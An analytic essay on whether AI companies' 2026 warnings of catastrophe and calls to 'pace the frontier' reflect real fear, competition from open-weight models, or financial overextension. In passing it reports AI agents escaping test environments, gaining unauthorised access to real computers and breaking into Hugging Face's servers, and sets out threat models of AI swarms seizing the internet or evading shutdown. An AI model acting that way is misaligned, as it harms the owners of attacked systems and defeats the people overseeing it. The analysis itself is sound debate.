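# Is AI doomerism better explained by a stalled frontier or by the financial overextension of AI companies?

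## What is AI doomerism, and why are its motives in dispute?

AI doomerism is the view, or the public expression of it, that advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The label is often dismissive. In the 2000s and 2010s, the view circulated mainly among academics and on web forums such as LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. By September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were expressing a version of it and asking for slower development of the technology they sell.

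That combination is odd enough that many people have looked for an explanation other than fear. Some critics think the best AI models have stopped pulling ahead of rivals that anyone can download for free, so their makers need another way to hold off the competition. Others think the companies have promised to spend more money than they can earn, and that talk of catastrophe either props up their value or gives them a respectable excuse to spend less. The people giving the warnings may also be sincere.

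### What "doom" refers to

The central fear is losing control of an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Such a system could gain enough money, computing power or access to other machines that people could no longer correct it or switch it off. The worst outcome would be human extinction. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious. Researchers call a person's estimate of the probability of doom "P(doom)", and people who put it at 10% get called doomers, as do people who put it at 90%. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

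Some people use the word more narrowly, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he urged readers to avoid doomerism, by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. Amodei is not a doomer by this definition, though he is among the most prominent doomers by the common one.

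Mass unemployment is a separate fear that is often also called AI doomerism. Brian Merchant's Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023) treats the two together, mentioning the robot apocalypse and, a few lines later, a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace 300 million jobs. The difference matters for judging motives, because a company that says its software will replace office workers is more or less describing what it hopes to sell to their employers. Saying that the software might kill everyone, including those employers, is a much stranger way to sell it.

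Another kind of doom is a stock market crash, which has nothing to do with dangerous machines. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), the novelist and technology critic argued that the speculative bubble is the real danger and that worrying about whether AI can do your job is unproductive. Someone can expect a crash and find the idea of extinction absurd, or the reverse. Investors also seem to separate the two. Peck (2026) reported in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that they weren't troubled by the prospect of an AI apocalypse, even in a week when it was widely covered in the news.

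### The frontier, its free rivals and the price of a company

A language model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the long, expensive computation that sets them. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) usually keep their best models closed, meaning that they hold the weights on their own servers and charge for access.

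An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone with suitable computers can use it without paying the developer for each use, and hosting firms can compete to offer it cheaply. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

A "stalled frontier" can mean two different things. In an absolute stall, the best models improve more slowly than they used to. In a relative stall, the best closed models lose some of their lead over the best open-weight models, however fast both are improving. If the open-weight models' lag fell from a year to three months while all models improved rapidly, there would be a relative stall but no absolute one, and customers would see only progress.

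A company's valuation is the price of the whole company, based on what investors last paid for part of it. If a fund pays $1 billion for 1% of a company, the valuation is $100 billion, although nobody has paid $100 billion and the company may never have made a profit. Investors pay such prices because they expect large earnings later. In an initial public offering, a company sells shares on a stock exchange for the first time, so the general public can also invest in the hope of those earnings. Financial overextension means valuations, debts or spending commitments larger than the company's likely earnings can support.

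The two suspicions are related, because losing its lead would also hurt a company's finances. A company cannot charge much for a closed model if a free one will match it within weeks.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Coxon added that some people building AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

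The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with them and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making an AI system's aims match its makers' intentions), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Coxon had anticipated the objection that his fears were a "marketing stunt" and denied it, but the denial settles little because someone performing a stunt would also deny it.

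Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was speed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought that, if left unchecked, this process could move too fast for anyone to understand and control the results.

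His other reason was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei granted that the damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same bad aims could, perhaps within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall well short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to keep growing from there if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

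He said he had not asked for this earlier because a pause made little sense to him in 2023, when nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models were informative enough that an extra year or two of research might greatly reduce the risk. He wanted pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability without halting development, and he proposed to achieve it through outside inspection and coordination between companies and governments.

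Other AI leaders backed Amodei within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). He published at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Altman had also told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI tools, and that the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards.

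Altman also said that Saturday that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. This decision can support rival explanations. If he meant what he said, he gave up a very large payday for the sake of safety. A sceptic about OpenAI's finances could just as easily conclude that the company was not ready to disclose them and had found a flattering reason to wait.

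That same night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain, and the American midterm elections were less than two months away. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China. The Chinese government dismissed the whole thing as "fearmongering".

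Journalists and bloggers said more about motives. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, pointed out that Coxon was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months, and argued that the panic drew attention away from regulators who no longer function. Bode also interpreted Coxon as believing that software would soon gain human-level awareness and destroy humanity. The warnings quoted by the Associated Press concern systems that can "hack anything" and acquire power and resources, and do not mention awareness. Bode thinks the fear of automated hacking is largely genuine.

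Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accused AI companies of using unproven talk of extinction to get their smaller rivals restricted. Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, thought the warnings looked desperate. He compared the companies to the banks of 2008, which had argued that they were too big to fail, and warned that the public might again have to pay. This is the relief version of the financial explanation, in which companies issue warnings to excuse lower spending or to secure public support. Howell acknowledged a difficulty with his argument, which is that companies planning to list at valuations above a trillion dollars would be expected to praise their products rather than disparage them.

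A month later, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorted the suspicions into hype, distraction from nearer harms, and regulatory capture, which he judged the most popular. He considers all three clearly false, partly because the same people gave the same warnings before they had companies that could benefit. A stalled frontier and strained finances are proposed reasons why such motives would have become pressing in 2026 in particular.

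### Older forms of the suspicion

The idea that frightening talk about a technology can serve the people selling it is older than the current boom. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, named one form of it "criti-hype." *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) describes criti-hype as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around the technology it attacks. The critic accepts the seller's inflated claims but treats what they describe as bad instead of good.

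Sharma's example is software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy, but Sharma considers the task impossible in principle. A law written to address Merkley's worry might ban the software at protests but still allow it in job interviews and criminal investigations, where it does harm because it doesn't work. The software's makers could also cite Merkley's statement as evidence that it works.

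Criti-hype is a charge against critics, and it can apply to sincere ones such as Merkley, who had nothing to sell. But anyone making the charge has to show, for each system, that the claims are inflated. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computers, so a person who worries about AI agents breaking into computers is not repeating an inflated claim.

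Vinsel discussed chatbots himself in *Don’t Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023). He argued that stories about how an invention will change society drive technology bubbles, and that the early stories are almost always wrong. Forecasters cannot foresee the uses people will find for a new tool. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, whether of catastrophe or of little change.

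Merchant's column, published on 31 March 2023, directed the accusation at AI's sellers instead of its critics. An open letter that week had called for a pause in AI development, and Altman had described himself as "a little bit scared" of his own technology. Merchant asked why an executive would keep telling the public how worried he was about his product, and concluded that doomsaying served OpenAI's marketing in two ways. It made ordinary users curious to try something so alarming. More importantly, it frightened corporate customers into buying, because a company that expects an upheaval does not want only its competitors to be equipped for it. Merchant cited the historian David Noble, who found that fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 80s. This is the sales-pitch version of the financial explanation, in which warnings raise a company's value by making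 its product look powerful.

Merchant also argued that people who truly feared their own tool would not attach it to a search engine that billions can use. Altman replied that early release lets a company make its mistakes while the stakes are still low.

*The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt, repeated Merchant's argument under the slogan "The paranoia is the marketing." An article in Scientific American argued that corporate labs use the phrase "existential risk" to steer regulators towards imaginary dangers and away from real ones. In *The real AI fight*, Doctorow (2023) mocked both the people who want to accelerate AI and the people who fear it for sharing a foolish belief, and tagged the post "criti-hype" and "ai doomers".

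The 2023 argument only partly applies in 2026. Noble's account of anxious managers explains why a seller might exaggerate the upheaval that automation will bring to an industry, but not why the seller would then ask to slow down, which gives customers a reason to wait.

### Motive and truth

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof leaks would like the job, but the homeowner can check the attic. If there is a puddle on the floor, the roofer's motives no longer matter. Accepting a claim because of its source is the same fallacy, so Coxon's resignation does not prove him right.

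The 2023 New Lines Magazine essay *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces Yudkowsky's beliefs to an online community that had spent years obsessing over one subject. The essayist concedes that this origin does not make the beliefs wrong, but considers it a reason to approach them sceptically.

Motive comes back into it when there is no attic to inspect. Outsiders cannot see much of what AI companies know about their newest models, so they have to rely on testimony, and then it matters how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Some invented numbers make this concrete. A listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A disinterested expert would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. When the expert does raise it, the listener's estimate should rise to

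0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Now suppose the expert stands to profit from alarm and would raise it 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The estimate then stays at 10%. Proof of an ulterior motive would cancel the warning as evidence, but it would not show that the danger is less likely than it seemed before the warning, which is what people usually want from such a proof.

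This discount applies more to some of Amodei's reasons than to others. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, so nobody has to take Amodei's word for what the agents did. He supported his claim that AI has begun to speed up AI research with accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. The forecast of six to twelve months is his own judgement, so listeners have little reason to accept it beyond their trust in him.

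Another way to judge AI companies' motives is by their conduct. The computer scientist Cal Newport coined the phrase "doom trolling" for companies that publish alarming reports about their own products. In *Dear AI Companies*, he argues that if they believe the warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of shareholders. A reader replied beneath the post that fossil fuel companies, facing a comparable conflict in the 1970s, went to great lengths to hide the danger. Hiding danger is the more familiar effect of a profit motive, so anyone who argues that profit leads AI companies to advertise it has to explain why AI is different.

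Newport's dilemma also leaves out the position Amodei claims to hold, that if one company stopped alone, it would deprive people of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian governments. That belief is convenient for the head of an AI company, but he may hold it sincerely. Sincerity is hard to tell from calculation here, because either would lead a company to warn the public and keep building.

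## How could a stalled frontier or strained finances lead companies to warn of catastrophe?

A company that warned of catastrophe for strategic reasons would have to expect some benefit. Many critics suggest several benefits at once and skip some of the steps that would lead from business trouble to warnings of extinction. Some of those steps are doubtful, and some of the critics' accounts contradict each other.

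### When a lead stops being worth much

Most people who blame a stalled frontier mean a relative stall, in which free or cheap models narrow the gap with the best closed ones. In *Freeze the Board*, the blogger Tursor (2026) traces how that could lead to a call to slow down.

According to Tursor, the companies' valuations rest partly on the assumption that intelligence will stay scarce. If only a few firms can gather the money, chips, electricity and researchers to make it, everyone else has to buy it from them. Tursor thinks this scarcity is ending, because most customers need only enough intelligence for the job they are paying for, and that keeps getting cheaper. A law firm, for example, needs software that works well with its documents and clients, and gains nothing if the software is also good at astrophysics.

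Tursor's best example is Ramp, a finance software company that trained a specialised model of 35 billion parameters. The model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus at searching spreadsheets and was smaller, faster and cheaper to run. Other companies could do the same, since each has its own code, records and daily decisions to train a model on. Tursor compares OpenAI's position to that of a steelmaker that could still sell steel while other companies got rich making cars from it.

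A company in that position could cut its prices, build something better, or try to stop the race while it is still ahead. If it slowed down alone, a rival would overtake it, but if all the leading companies slowed down together, they would keep their positions. Competition law normally forbids that kind of agreement, so the companies would need to give the government a very good reason to permit it, such as a danger to all of humanity.

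Tursor points out that Amodei himself listed a commercial benefit of coordination: companies could gain time for safety work without losing ground to each other. Alvaro Bedoya, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American competition law, warned against letting established companies use such an agreement to shut out cheaper newcomers.

But Tursor also allows that the danger may be real, and companies acting out of fear would have the same problem with their rivals as companies acting out of greed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Either fear or greed would therefore lead companies to ask for a joint slowdown.

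A lead can also lose its value without shrinking. The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that established firms often improve a product beyond what most customers can use, which lets cheaper, good-enough rivals enter the market. The Christensen Institute's *Are frontier AI models overshooting the Job to Be Done?* applies this idea to AI. If it holds, the best closed models could stay a year ahead of the open-weight ones, or pull further ahead, and their makers would still struggle to charge extra for most work. Tursor's explanation therefore depends less on how far the open-weight models lag than on how many customers will pay extra for the more advanced closed ones.

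A bigger problem with the explanation is that slowing down normally shrinks a company's lead. Suppose the best closed models gain 10 points a month on some test and open-weight models follow four months behind, so the closed models stay 40 points ahead. If the makers of the closed models halve their pace and the open-weight models stay four months behind, the lead falls to 20 points. If the open-weight developers instead keep their old pace, they draw level in eight months. A company that cared only about its lead would therefore not want to slow down unless something also held its followers back.

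*Is There a Secret Reason for the Industry-Wide AI Slowdown?* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the technology journalist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who argues in Computerworld that the big American companies may hope a slowdown will keep their "lesser rivals, in the US anyway" from catching up. That could happen if the American government imposed the slowdown on everyone within its reach. But Vaughan-Nichols limits his claim to rivals in the US, and the open-weight models that worry American companies most are Chinese.

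Slowing down might also hold back Chinese developers, if they depend on copying. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If followers learn mainly from the leaders' latest models, they have less to learn from when the leaders release fewer. But this would at best keep followers the same number of months behind, and the example above shows that a lead of the same number of months is worth less when everyone is moving slowly. To protect a lead, the companies need rules that restrict their rivals much more than they need to slow down themselves.

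### If the models had stopped improving

An absolute stall would give companies a different reason to talk about danger. Investors have paid for rapid improvement. If a company's next model were hardly better than its last, the company could admit that it had run out of ideas, or it could say that it was slowing down because the technology had become too dangerous. The second explanation is far more flattering, and the company would be giving up only progress it couldn't make anyway.

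The technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* on 19 August, three weeks before the September warnings, that the frontier seemed "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake.

Siegler's evidence gives little support to the theory of a flattering excuse, though. He linked the pause to a White House plan to vet the most capable models before their wide release, and to Hassabis's proposal for a body that would test them. If those plans slowed releases, the alarm caused the pause rather than the pause causing the alarm. A gap between releases is also weak evidence about what companies are running on their own servers. At the end of July, Axios had described a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities", which is hard to reconcile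 with a stalled frontier.

### Danger as advertising

The sales-pitch version of the financial explanation is simpler. AI companies need enormous amounts of money, investors fund companies with powerful products, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful. Merchant's 2023 column was mostly about frightening customers into buying, while the 2026 versions of the argument are more about investors.

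Doctorow has argued for this version since 2023. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (2023), he discussed Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel who told a conference about a simulation in which an AI drone killed its operator for getting in the way of its mission. The simulation had never taken place, and Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. Doctorow explained the story's appeal by saying that it had a "business-model". But Hamilton worked for the Air Force, not an AI company, so the episode is better evidence that frightening stories spread easily than that people tell them for profit.

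In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Doctorow told readers of *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026) that repeating stories about how dangerous AI products were helped the companies "raise more investment capital". To make the incident less frightening, he described how such a system works. A simple program tells a chatbot that it is taking part in a hacking contest and asks what to do first. The program runs the commands the chatbot suggests, adds the results to its next question, and asks again. The chatbot was trained on records of many human hacking contests, including some in which players broke the organisers' limits, so it sometimes suggests doing the same. Doctorow concluded that the agents were not setting their own goals.

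This is a useful description, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, called this the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. The agents got into a real company's servers, whether they thought of the trick themselves or remembered it from a transcript.

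Someone might invest in AI because of stories they consider foolish. *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (Doctorow, 2026) explains how, using the economist John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which a judge wins by choosing the face that the other judges will choose. An investor who thinks AI is worthless can still make money by buying before the believers do and selling before they lose faith. Such an investor cares whether a salesman can convince your boss that AI can do your job, even if it can't.

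Warnings work best as a sales pitch when they are about jobs. A boss who believes AI can replace staff may buy it, and those purchases make the investment in AI look better. No customer buys a product because it might cause human extinction. Warnings about hacking fall in between, because software that can find a way into a computer system can also help the system's owner close it. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the business analyst Ben Thompson remarked in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that the company had introduced it "by focusing on its dangers", as it often did. Anthropic was offering Mythos as a way to find and fix security flaws, so the ability it warned about was nearly the same as the one it was selling.

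Antitrust lawyers and campaigners have their own version of this argument. Matthew Scherer is a fellow of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes concentrated corporate power. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he complains that even the industry's critics accept its main claim, that AI is about to transform everything. His example is Sanders, whose staff asked ChatGPT for an estimate and then reported that AI could replace 97 million jobs. Sanders has since warned of extinction as well. Scherer thinks that belief in an imminent transformation sustains a dangerous bubble, in which the large technology companies will spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, much of it borrowed.

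Scherer's argument concerns the effect of the warnings more than the motive for them. If talk of an apocalypse inflates the bubble, it does so whether the speaker is a cynical executive or a frightened senator. Evidence that warnings raise valuations would therefore not show why Amodei gave one.

It is also unclear that a warning should raise a company's value even if everyone believes it. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that a company will build a machine worth $5 trillion, and an 80% chance that, if it does, the government will let it sell the machine and keep the profits. They should value that prospect at

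0.10 × 0.80 × $5 trillion = $400 billion.

Now the chief executive announces that the machine could kill people. Investors double their estimate of the chance that it will be powerful, to 20%, and halve their estimate of the chance that the company will be free to sell it, to 40%. The two changes cancel out, so the prospect is still worth $400 billion. The warning works as a sales pitch only on investors who conclude that the machine is powerful but overlook the risk of a ban. That risk is harder to overlook when the company asks the government for restrictions.

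If the warnings were a sales pitch, we would also expect executives to sound more alarmed in public than in private. *They Deleted the Brake* (Andreasen, 2026) reports Coxon's account that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press and admitted to greater fear in private. Hubinger, who does not run a company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei's essay three days later was most concrete about damage well short of extinction. This fits Coxon's account, though a careful executive making a sales pitch might also leave the most extreme claims to staff.

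### Danger as an excuse

In the relief version, the companies have promised to spend more than they can earn and would like to spend less. But a company that cuts back alone looks as if it is failing, and its customers may leave for a rival with a better model. If the companies all cut back together and give safety as the reason, none of them has to admit to being short of money.

Slower progress could turn an AI company's loss into a profit. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and then earns $1 billion a month, after running costs, until a better model replaces it. If the better model arrives after four months, the company loses $2 billion. If it arrives after nine months, the company makes $3 billion with the same customers and the same price.

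Vaughan-Nichols makes this argument as well as the one about rivals, writing that a slowdown could help OpenAI "save cash on R&D". The two fit together awkwardly, because spending less on research is a strange way to stay ahead of rivals unless they have to spend less too. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, puts more weight on money. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch". On this account, a slowdown would improve the company's appeal by making it look less extravagant rather than making its product look more powerful.

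Howell makes the most dramatic case for the relief version. He cites a Financial Times report of a leaked presentation in which OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion in cash by 2030, and to run out in 2028 unless it raised more. He is also alarmed by $71 billion of what he calls "chip-lease debt" at Anthropic. Separate companies borrow to build data centres and lease them to the AI company, so if the AI company's sales fall short and it stops paying the leases, the losses could spread as mortgage losses spread through the banks in 2008. Howell then adds the other explanation, interpreting Amodei's request for waivers of competition law as a request to form a cartel, with regulation to handicap emerging rivals.

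Howell doesn't explain how a warning of catastrophe would lead to the public bailout he fears, but such warnings could convince politicians that advanced AI is both vital and dangerous. The government would then start to supervise the companies closely and come to depend on them. If one of them couldn't pay its debts, letting it collapse would look reckless, because nobody would know who would end up with its models. So the government would lend it money, as it lent money to the banks.

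Warnings of catastrophe could also hurt shareholders, because a government that believed a product was too dangerous to leave in private hands might take over the company that makes it. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that if the two companies fail financially, the United States should take them over and run them as national laboratories under democratic control. Executives who convince the public that their products are that dangerous strengthen the case for nationalization.

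The companies also have an easier way to ask for public support, which is to cite competition with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes them seeking ambitious and unconditional government help to build more data centres and reach human-level AI before China does. Under that argument, any restraint on the companies is unpatriotic, so a company that asks for restraint undermines its own case. If a company wanted only public money, it would do better to keep talking about China and not mention extinction.

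The sales-pitch and relief versions both attribute the warnings to strained finances, but they make opposite claims about investors. In the sales-pitch version, warnings persuade investors to put in more money, which the company then spends. In the relief version, the company is preparing to spend less and uses the warnings as an excuse; it needs public sympathy partly because it expects investors to become less generous. Doctorow thinks each retelling of the danger helps to raise capital. Howell thinks that "no one is going to invest" in an industry that admits to such liabilities, and that the scare probably left OpenAI with little choice but to delay its stock market listing.

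Both accounts could be right about different investors. A warning of catastrophe might excite a venture capital fund, which expects most of its investments to fail and a few to change the world, but terrify a pension fund. The same warning might also have attracted investors in 2023 and stopped attracting them by 2026, once governments began to take it seriously. But a critic has to say which investors are supposed to be reacting and whether the warnings attract them or drive them away. Otherwise no valuation could count against the critic, who could take a rise as proof that the warnings are advertising and a fall as proof that they are an excuse.

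A further difficulty with Howell's own version is that if the warnings scared investors away, they worsened the shortage of money that was supposed to explain them. He calls this desperation, and desperate companies do sometimes hurt themselves, but in that case the warnings were a mistake rather than a clever plan.

### How the two explanations can become one

A stalled frontier and strained finances can both be part of one causal sequence, which starts with customers looking for cheaper models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, whose corporate clients had seen their AI bills double almost every other month. Wang gave the example of a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers, a total of $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. "Not everything needs a Claude Opus 4.6," Wang said, and such companies were starting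 to send simple jobs to cheaper models.

A 20% price cut can halve an AI company's margin. If the company charges $10 for work that costs it $6 in computing, it keeps $4. If a cheaper rival forces the price down to $8, it keeps $2. An investor who values the company at 30 times its yearly profit should now think it is worth half as much, even if it has as many customers as before. Its debts and chip contracts haven't shrunk. A company can therefore become overextended without borrowing more, because its competitors have improved.

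Doctorow offers the most complete version of the argument that combines both explanations, in two September articles. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he claims that the companies lose money on each new customer. Even if they could fix this, he argues, they still couldn't settle down and earn a return, because customers can change chatbots at almost no cost. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), he reports that scores of OpenAI's best customers left for Anthropic after a major update to Claude. Makers of AI gadgets at a Las Vegas trade show told him that they could switch suppliers with the click of a mouse if theirs raised its prices.

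Doctorow says AI companies like to compare themselves to a railway, which costs a fortune to build and then earns money for decades. He replies that as soon as one company finishes its track, a rival opens a faster line next to it, and the building has to start again. He thinks the companies would love to agree to stop, but competition law forbids the agreement, and Chinese open-weight models, which he puts only four months behind, would keep improving in the meantime. A threat from superintelligence helps with both problems because it gives the government a reason to permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models. As evidence that technology companies like to avoid competing, Doctorow cites the secret deals in which several of them promised not to hire each other's engineers, and the more than $20 billion a year that Google pays Apple, which he regards as a bribe to stay out of the search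 business.

Doctorow's explanation involves a relative stall but not an absolute one. He thinks the companies are in trouble because the leading models keep being overtaken. If progress had stopped, the ruinous rebuilding would have stopped too. Money matters more to his explanation than to Tursor's. If Chinese models were five years behind, the companies in Tursor's account would have little to worry about, but in Doctorow's they would still be unable to afford their race with each other and would still want a truce.

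Doctorow's argument is weakest at its last step, where he writes that a government which accepts the danger "must" excuse the companies from competition law. A government can accept that something is dangerous and do nothing, or respond in another way. The companies also didn't need to warn of superintelligence to get action against Chinese rivals. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already threatening sanctions against Chinese firms for distilling American models, and that a White House official had accused Moonshot of building its Kimi model that way. The Trump administration was eager to hear about theft but not about extinction, so a chief executive who wanted protection from China could have complained only about theft.

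### Favourable rules without a crisis

Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, made an accusation against AI companies that does not rely on any of these chains. In the July interview with Axios, he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and said that some companies hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage". In September, while Amodei was repeating his call for a slowdown at a conference in San Francisco, Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so Huang had his own reasons to oppose a slowdown.

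Huang's charge doesn't depend on a shrinking lead or a shortage of money, because any established company, even one with plenty of money and no serious rivals, might like rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow. This makes the charge easy to believe, but it also means the charge can't explain why the calls for a slowdown came in 2026. A shrinking lead or a shortage of money might explain the timing, if either existed.

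In *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026), Doctorow joked that Huang suddenly remembered that Nvidia's chips were for ordinary cloud software, not for making a god, once its best customers began asking everyone to stop buying chips. The change was less sudden than that, since Huang was already dismissing the idea of an AI apocalypse in July, two months before Amodei's essay.

In the same post, Doctorow suggests that the warnings come from a mix of sincere and cynical people. Newport, despite his complaints about "doom trolling", had just said on a podcast that he rejects the idea that the warnings are marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture. He thinks many AI executives really are terrified, based on what they have said and done over many years. Doctorow accepts that some are, but thinks they share their boardrooms with cynics who find the fear useful, and that each group believes it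 is using the other. That is plausible for any large company, but it makes the companies' motives harder to determine, because someone who believes a warning might have written it and a cynical colleague might have approved it.

### Thompson's overhangs

Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that the call for pacing comes from a real concern about safety, and that pacing "also happens to address several distinct problems" for the leading companies. He thinks a single person could have both motives, and that a company could benefit from a slowdown because its technology is improving so fast.

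Thompson calls these problems overhangs. They build up when models improve faster than the businesses around them can adjust, and they would shrink if the models improved more slowly. One is the capability overhang, which usually means the gap between what models can do and what people have done with them. Thompson has no doubt that the capabilities exist. In March he argued that AI agents were so useful, and used so much computing power, that there was no infrastructure bubble and the world would need all the data centres under construction. By September, after starting several software projects with the help of agents, he was even more convinced.

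Thompson was less sure who would profit. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, feeds it information and carries out its instructions. He holds that profits in an industry move from parts that are easy to swap to parts that work only in combination. In March he thought that models and harnesses worked only in combination. Claude Opus 4.5 had impressed people largely because of changes to Claude Code, the harness Anthropic built for it, which suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could keep customers who wanted the whole package.

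Two things made Thompson waver. He built a harness himself, with an agent's help, and found it very difficult but possible. Microsoft had also been his main example of a company that needed Anthropic's package, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that Microsoft was using its own harness, which could switch between models from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and any open-weight model a customer preferred. If large customers can do this, models become interchangeable, and a company that only makes models is in a bad position however good they are.

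Tursor noticed the same thing from the rivals' side, arguing that an ordinary model with memory, tools and enough attempts can do work that it could not do alone. That gives customers one more reason not to pay for the best model. A slowdown would give Anthropic and OpenAI time to build products that customers find harder to leave. They would benefit from that time even if their models were far ahead of everyone else's and still improving rapidly, so Thompson's account doesn't depend on a stall of either kind. Given his view of the demand for computing power, it doesn't depend on overextended finances either.

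Thompson criticises the people whose sincerity he accepts. He compares their beliefs to a religion that treats questions as heresy, and the summary of an earlier article in his newsletter, Stratechery (2026), calls Amodei's plan unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". In June he had argued that Anthropic's sincere belief in its safety mission gave it a convenient licence to do things that were good for business, such as collecting sensitive customer data. It would have been easier for him to call the whole thing a trick, so his refusal to do so deserves some weight, although he is still judging other people's minds from the outside.

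*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Venkatesh Rao, 2026) makes a related argument under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants AI as soon as possible could support pacing too, if careful development prevents accidents that would set the whole industry back.

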